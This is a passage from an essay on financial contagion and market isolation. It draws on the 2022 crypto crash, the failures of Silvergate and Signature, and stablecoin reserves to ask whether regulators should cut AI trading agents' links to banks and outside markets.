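The economists Kristin Forbes and Roberto Rigobon explained in *No Contagion, Only Interdependence* (2002) that two markets become more correlated when one becomes more volatile, even if the link between them is no stronger than before. A regulator who sees prices fall together on both sides of an interface during a crisis may therefore be wrong to conclude that losses are crossing it.

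For example, the agents' market and the outside market might normally have a correlation of 0.4, where 0 means their prices are unrelated and 1 means they move in lockstep. If the agents' market becomes three times as volatile and nothing else changes, the correlation rises to about 0.79. The same link now transmits much larger movements, which outweigh the other influences on outside prices.

Forbes and Rigobon corrected for this with the formula

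r / √(1 + d(1 − r²)),

where r is the correlation during the crisis and d is the proportional increase in the variance of the market where the crisis began. Variance is the square of volatility, so tripling the volatility makes it nine times as large, and d is 8. The formula then turns 0.79 back into about 0.4. After this correction, they found almost no rise in the correlations between national share markets during the American crash of 1987, the Mexican devaluation of 1994 and the Asian crisis of 1997.

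They counted a link as contagion only if it grew stronger. That definition is too narrow for deciding whether to cut a link, because a link that is no stronger than usual can still carry heavy losses. Their correction assumes that no outside event moves both markets and that the second market does not affect the first. A regulator can use it to avoid reading too much into a rising correlation, but not to tell whether the agents' sales or a false headline caused the fall.

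Nagaraj and Lee similarly conclude that total losses among AI agents look much the same whether a hidden common cause hit the agents, one agent's failure set off the next, or the agents deferred to each other. To tell these apart, someone has to change which agents can communicate with each other, then see what happens.

One way to tell contagion from a common shock would be to keep some isolated copies of widely used models. They would receive the same news as everyone else but no prices or messages from the agents behind the interface. If the isolated copies also decided to sell, a cut would not have prevented that decision. If only the connected agents sold, contagion would be the more likely explanation. The copies would need instructions similar to those of real agents, whose owners may not want to disclose them. Timing could also help, since contagion should reach agents with direct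 links to the remainder first, while a common shock should hit agents with and without such links at about the same time.

Whether a cut is worth making can depend on how much of the loss would cross the interfaces. In the earlier example, a cut saves the outside $8 billion of a $10 billion loss, but only if the whole loss would cross the interfaces. If $7 billion would instead come from outside agents reacting to the same news, the cut would block 80% of the other $3 billion and save $2.4 billion. A cut that costs $5 billion is therefore worth making in the first case, but it does more harm than good if most of the loss has a common cause.

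### Could variety weaken a common shock?

Agents with the same model may act differently because their owners give them different aims, instructions and amounts of money. The worry about a common shock assumes that they act alike, but a pension fund might tell its agent to buy after a large fall, while a day trader tells an agent with the same model to sell. These two agents would trade with each other, and the price would fall less. Owners of self-hosted agents can also retrain their models, so the remainder could be more varied than the agents outside.

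Kohli's simulation supports part of this argument. Giving agents different thresholds for automatic selling reduced the market-wide fall by 52%, and spreading each sale over five days reduced it by 24%. Combining both measures with a limit on the agents' total daily trading when selling became heavy reduced it by 63%, with no measurable cost to clients. But adding random differences to the models' opinions made clients trade far more and increased the fall by up to 12%.

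Agents may be less varied than their owners' aims suggest. Wang and Saxena point out that people who build trading agents tend to copy a few published designs, which share models and news feeds. Even owners with different aims might all want to sell a stablecoin that seems to have lost its reserves.

Regulators could require more variety only from operators they can reach, but that may be enough to protect the outside, since those operators run the agents whose selling would do the damage there. Loss limits worked in Wang and Saxena's simulation, but if every broker's limit makes agents sell after a 15% loss, it becomes another rule that makes everyone sell at once. Brokers could set different limits for different accounts, or use limits that halt an agent's trading but don't sell what it owns.

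## Has keeping crypto apart from banks contained earlier crashes?

Cryptocurrency is the closest real test of the argument for cutting links. No authority can switch off Bitcoin or Ethereum, because thousands of computers around the world keep them running. For years, regulators in many countries discouraged banks from dealing with them. The 2022 crash, in which cryptocurrencies lost most of their value, tested how well this separation worked.

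The separation was in place before the crash, so it is an example of segmentation rather than of cutting links during a crisis. It can show whether having few links protects banks, but not whether anyone could close many links quickly.

### Ban, contain or regulate

FTX, a large cryptocurrency exchange, went bankrupt in November 2022. Two months later, three economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, set out what governments could do. Aquilina, Frost and Schrimpf (2023), in *Addressing the risks in crypto*, described three options, which governments could combine:

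- Ban some or all crypto activities.
- Contain crypto by limiting the money that flows in and out of it, its other links to banks and its use for ordinary payments.
- Regulate crypto companies much like the banks and exchanges they resemble.

A crypto ban that worked would prevent all the harm, along with any useful inventions, but people find ways around bans. China banned crypto activity in late 2021, and by one estimate crypto use there rose in 2022.

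Containment protects banks without requiring anyone to stop using crypto, but Aquilina and colleagues had two doubts about it. One was that even if regulators keep banks away from crypto, a hedge fund with fewer restrictions could still invest in it and endanger the bank that finances the fund. Suppose a fund has $100 million, borrows another $100 million from a bank, and puts everything into crypto. If prices fall 75% before the bank can make the fund sell, only $50 million is left to repay the loan, and the bank loses the other $50 million even though it never owned crypto.

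The other doubt was that containment does nothing to protect crypto investors from fraud, and that they may demand compensation after a crash even though the government never promised any.

### The case for isolation

In *Let Crypto Burn* (2022), a post on their blog Money and Banking, the economists Stephen Cecchetti and Kim Schoenholtz proposed a much stricter form of containment: banning banks, brokers, insurers, pension funds, custodians and clearing houses from taking any part in crypto. These firms could not own it, accept it as collateral or give customers access to it. They wrote that "the process might as well be occurring on Mars" if nearly all transactions stayed inside the crypto world.

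They also opposed new rules specific to crypto, arguing that official oversight would make it look respectable and lead investors to expect a rescue. They compared crypto to World of Warcraft, an online game with its own economy and more than 120 million players. No financial regulator oversees that economy, and no player expects the government to cover their losses.

Peter Conti-Brown, who teaches financial regulation at the Wharton School, argued against Cecchetti in the Brookings Institution's public debate *Should Crypto Be Regulated by the Federal Government?* (2022). He agreed that Congress should not create a separate system of crypto law. But he thought it was too late to isolate crypto, because investors had already mixed it with other investments and drawn in lenders from the banking system. He also thought that leaving crypto alone would let companies offer what were really bank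 accounts without following the rules for banks.

Cecchetti and Schoenholtz expected an isolated crypto market to wither. Hyun Song Shin, then head of research at the BIS, was less sure, writing in *The great crypto crisis is upon us* (2022) that the idea that crypto would disappear by itself "may be wishful thinking". He thought even a small group of enthusiasts could keep it going until financial conditions improved and new companies brought in investors.

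The case for isolating crypto from banks depends heavily on the belief that crypto is useless, because cutting off something that does nothing for the real economy costs almost nothing. We can't assume that AI agents are useless. A company whose agents order its supplies would lose money every day they couldn't make payments, so strict isolation of agents would need to prevent much larger losses than isolation of crypto to be worthwhile.

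### The crash of 2022

The worst of the crash came in May, when the stablecoin TerraUSD collapsed along with LUNA, the token it depended on, and in November, when FTX failed. By then the total value of cryptocurrencies had fallen by about 75% from its peak a year earlier, according to Schoenholtz and Cecchetti's *Financial Times* article *Let Crypto Burn*. The peak was roughly $3 trillion, so owners had lost more than $2 trillion on paper.

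The collapses barely affected banks and ordinary markets. Aquilina and colleagues concluded that crypto was still too small, and too weakly connected to the rest of finance, to threaten its stability. *Stablecoins and safe asset prices* (Ahmed and Aldasoro, 2025, revised February 2026) provides a rough measurement. It examines the 15 days before and after each of four events: the two collapses and two events that drew money into crypto. On average, an index of American financial conditions moved slightly and soon returned to its earlier level.

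An index like that can miss trouble at a single bank. In the weeks after FTX failed, the California bank Silvergate was running out of cash.

Having few links to banks probably helped, mainly because it limited borrowing. Suppose someone buys $10,000 of coins with savings and the price falls 75%. That person loses $7,500 and has no lender to pass the loss on to. If a bank had lent $8,000 against those coins, its collateral would be worth only $2,500, and it could lose $5,500. If banks had made many such loans in 2021, a fall of the same size could have caused a banking crisis.

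The crash was much worse for people invested in crypto than for those outside it. Aquilina, Cornelli and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptocurrencies and decentralised finance*, found that the largest bitcoin holders sold after the collapses of Terra and FTX, while small investors bought. Separating crypto from banks kept the losses away from the banks, and the public bore them instead.

### Silvergate and Signature

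Silvergate held dollar deposits for crypto exchanges and traders and ran a network that let them pay each other at any hour. This made it one of the main gateways between crypto and the dollar. Its deposits from crypto customers fell from $11.9 billion to $3.8 billion in the last three months of 2022. To cover the withdrawals, Silvergate sold $5.2 billion of securities and lost $718 million, because rising interest rates had lowered the securities' prices.

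The Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (2023) reports that these withdrawals caused a liquidity crisis and that a second large outflow followed in March 2023. Silvergate then announced that it would close and repay its depositors. It had not legally failed, and it cost the deposit insurance fund nothing, according to American Banker's *Fed OIG highlights shortcomings in Fed's oversight of Silvergate Bank*. The inspector general attributed the closure largely to the bank's dependence on crypto companies' deposits, its fast growth and its weak risk management. Banking Dive reported that the Federal Reserve, which supervised Silvergate, had also been too slow to act on the growing risks.

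Silvergate lost money because it had to sell assets to pay out deposits, not because it owned crypto. International banking rules agreed in December 2022 require a bank to have roughly a dollar of its own capital for each dollar it holds in bitcoin. Those rules would have done little for Silvergate, because they limit what a bank owns, and a deposit is money the bank owes. If Silvergate had kept the crypto companies' money in cash or at the central bank, it could have paid out the $8.1 billion without selling anything, though it would have earned less in the years before.

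The same rule could apply to a bank that takes deposits from AI agents or their gateways. If agents can withdraw $5 billion in an hour, the bank would need $5 billion it can pay out in that time.

Signature Bank in New York was much larger, with about $110 billion of assets, and roughly a fifth of its deposits came from crypto customers. On 10 March 2023, customers withdrew $18.6 billion within hours, about a fifth of all deposits. New York's financial regulator closed the bank two days later. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which had supervised Signature, mainly blamed poor management. The bank had grown quickly on deposits above the insurance limit, without proper plans for a run, and had not understood how trouble in crypto could affect it.

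Crypto was only part of the cause. Most of Signature's deposits came from other businesses, and the run began on the day Silicon Valley Bank failed. Aquilina, Cornelli and colleagues similarly call American banks' crypto depositors a "contributing factor" in the stress of March 2023, and one that surprised many supervisors. Their surprise gives reason to doubt the premise that officials know where the interfaces are. Silvergate and Signature had never hidden their crypto business, but many supervisors hadn't seen that depositors could spread a crypto crash to banks that barely invested in crypto.

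A freeze can ruin a gateway that has lent to agents, but it helps a bank that holds agents' deposits, because the bank keeps the money and doesn't have to sell securities. That alone might tempt a regulator to freeze agents' accounts. But freezing crypto customers' accounts wouldn't have saved Signature unless those customers had made most of the withdrawals, and other customers might have withdrawn their money faster once they heard that the bank had stopped paying some depositors.

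### A weekend without redemptions

In March 2023 a shock also travelled from banks into crypto. California's financial regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday 10 March, according to the Federal Reserve's review (2023). The bank mostly served technology companies, and its failure had little to do with crypto. The review's introductory letter calls the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" and says the bank's leaders failed to manage basic interest rate and liquidity risk.

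Circle, the company that issues USDC, then disclosed that $3.3 billion of the coin's roughly $40 billion in reserves was at Silicon Valley Bank. Normally, if USDC falls to 95 cents, a trader can buy it and redeem it for a dollar, which pushes the price back up. But banks were closed for the weekend, so Circle could not pay out dollars as usual, and the exchange Coinbase paused its own conversions. USDC fell to about 87 cents on Saturday.

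Even if Circle had lost all $3.3 billion it held at Silicon Valley Bank, the remaining reserves would have been worth about 92 cents per coin, so people who sold at 87 cents lost more than they would have by waiting. The price probably fell that low in part because nobody could redeem coins, though some holders may also have feared losses at other banks. The episode was an accidental example of what happens when an interface closes while people are worried.

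On Sunday evening, US authorities promised to protect all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature. Circle resumed redemptions on Monday, and the price returned to about a dollar.

So a public rescue that officials had designed for banks also helped crypto users. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz had wanted to avoid any expectation of rescue by leaving crypto outside the regulated system, but that could not work for a coin whose reserves were inside it. If AI agents keep their money in stablecoins, cutting them off from banks would not protect them from a bank failure either. Agents that lost money this way might default on each other, which could start a cascade that no agent had caused.

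### How the links have grown

Regulators have since allowed more of the links that containment was meant to prevent. In January 2023, Aquilina and colleagues cited the US Securities and Exchange Commission's refusal to approve funds that own bitcoin as an example of containment. The commission approved such funds in January 2024, after losing a court case, and approved funds that own ether later that year. Anyone with an ordinary brokerage account can now buy shares in these funds.

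These funds are a fairly safe link if investors don't borrow to buy them. A pension fund with 1% of its money in bitcoin would lose 0.75% of its assets in a fall like the one in 2022. But these funds give more people a stake in crypto, and banks and brokers can lend against shares in them as they do against other shares. Investors in the funds would also oppose a regulator who wanted to cut crypto off again.

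Banks have also moved closer to crypto. In early 2025, the three main federal bank regulators dropped rules that had required banks to notify them or get their agreement before starting crypto activities. The GENIUS Act also lets banks issue stablecoins through subsidiaries. *Crypto, tokenisation, and the future of payments* (Cecchetti and Schoenholtz, 2025) calls the law the most notable of the Trump administration's steps to integrate crypto into traditional finance.

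Aquilina, Cornelli and colleagues still described the links as "very limited" in April 2025, but expected them to grow. They rejected bans as neither desirable nor feasible. They proposed containing the risk at banks and regulating crypto services according to what those services do. By containment they mainly meant that a bank can survive a shock from crypto, including a sudden need to raise cash. Schrimpf (2023), in *Tackling the risks in crypto*, had defined the aim in much the same way. This form of containment doesn't require every link to be closed, so it can survive a leak that would defeat a plan to isolate crypto completely.

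### Stablecoins and Treasury bills

Stablecoin issuers have become large lenders to the US government. Ahmed and Aldasoro estimate that in December 2025 the issuers held $153 billion of Treasury bills, government debts lasting up to a year. The issuers had bought $33 billion of these in a year, about as much as the largest other investors. When customers redeem many coins at once, issuers may have to sell bills, which could hurt bill owners with no connection to crypto.

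To estimate the effect, Ahmed and Aldasoro used daily data from January 2021 to March 2025. They looked at stablecoin flows that followed rises and falls in crypto prices not explained by shares, interest rates, gold and other ordinary markets. Simply comparing flows with yields (the interest that bills pay at current prices) would be misleading, because high interest rates also make people less willing to hold coins that pay none. Ahmed and Aldasoro found that when $3.5 billion flowed into stablecoins over five trading days, the yield on three-month bills fell by 2.5 to 3.5 basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. The yield fell by 5 to 8 basis points when bills were scarce, but when they were plentiful the effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

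The May 2025 version of *Stablecoins and safe asset prices* also reported that outflows raised yields by 6 to 8 basis points, two to three times as much as inflows lowered them. That estimate is weak evidence because the 2026 revision omits it. Ahmed and Aldasoro still think outflows could have the larger effect in a crisis, because an issuer can choose when to buy but may have to sell immediately.

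Even a rise of 8 basis points would hardly hurt a bank. A three-month bill's price falls by only about a quarter of the rise in its yield, because the bill has a quarter of a year left. A bank with $10 billion of these bills would lose about $2 million. If yields rose in proportion to the outflow, a $100 billion run would raise them by about 2.3 percentage points and cost the bank $57 million. No outflow in the data was close to that size, so the second figure is only a rough guide. But it suggests that Treasury bills, like longer US government bonds, would do little to spread a cascade.

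Stablecoin issuers can also meet some redemptions with cash from maturing Treasury bills instead of selling them. Tether, the largest issuer, had about $186 billion of coins outstanding in January 2026 and kept 63% of its reserves, or about $117 billion, in bills. If those bills mature evenly over the next 13 weeks, Tether will receive about $9 billion a week. Limiting redemptions to that amount would prevent forced sales of its bills, although, like other withdrawal limits, it could set off a run.

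A larger danger would be a shortage of cash. Companies and money market funds hold Treasury bills because they can sell them immediately, and a huge sale by stablecoin issuers could make the bills hard to sell for a few days. The Federal Reserve could buy bills or lend against them, as it did in March 2020.

The data contain no run on all stablecoins at once. Over five trading days, Tether's coin once shrank by $8.7 billion, but the six largest coins combined never shrank by more than $4.0 billion. The other five must therefore have grown by at least $4.7 billion while Tether's shrank. Customers who distrusted one issuer could move to another, so total demand for Treasury bills fell less. A shock that hits many agents together might instead make them leave every issuer at once.

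### How agents would differ

The 2022 crash supports keeping links few before trouble starts. Regulated markets also seemed little affected by the crypto crash of October 2025 and the Kelp theft, although the links had grown by then. But crypto might be easier to contain than a cascade of AI agents.

Speed is one reason. The crypto crash took more than a year, and FTX failed six months after TerraUSD. Silvergate had weeks to sell securities and borrow. Signature had only hours, even though most of its customers were presumably people deciding for themselves whether to move their money. If agents made the same decisions in minutes, the authorities could not wait until Sunday evening to announce a guarantee. They would need to decide beforehand which deposits to protect.

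Agents may also be better at finding new routes. When Signature closed, Circle lost a bank that it used to create and redeem USDC, and on the Monday it began using another, Cross River. Most companies would find this harder, because applying to banks takes staff time. An agent could apply to many banks at once for almost nothing. Suppose each bank has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting a customer it should refuse. Such a customer has a 23% chance of getting an account by applying to five banks, but a 92% chance if an agent applies to 50.

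That calculation assumes each bank decides independently. If banks shared a list of owners whose agents they had refused, an owner's fiftieth application would be no more likely to succeed than the first, as long as the owner used the same identity. Regulators could require such a list, but owners would need a way to get off it, because the banks could all repeat one bank's mistake.

Agents are also likely to have stronger supporters than crypto had. The refusal to approve bitcoin funds ended within about a year after the BIS economists described it as containment, even though crypto did little for the wider economy. Businesses that save money by using agents would press for agents to have access to markets and banks, and every year without a cascade would make the barriers look less necessary. A rule that lets links grow only as fast as banks' cash and capital might last longer than one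 that tries to keep agents out completely.
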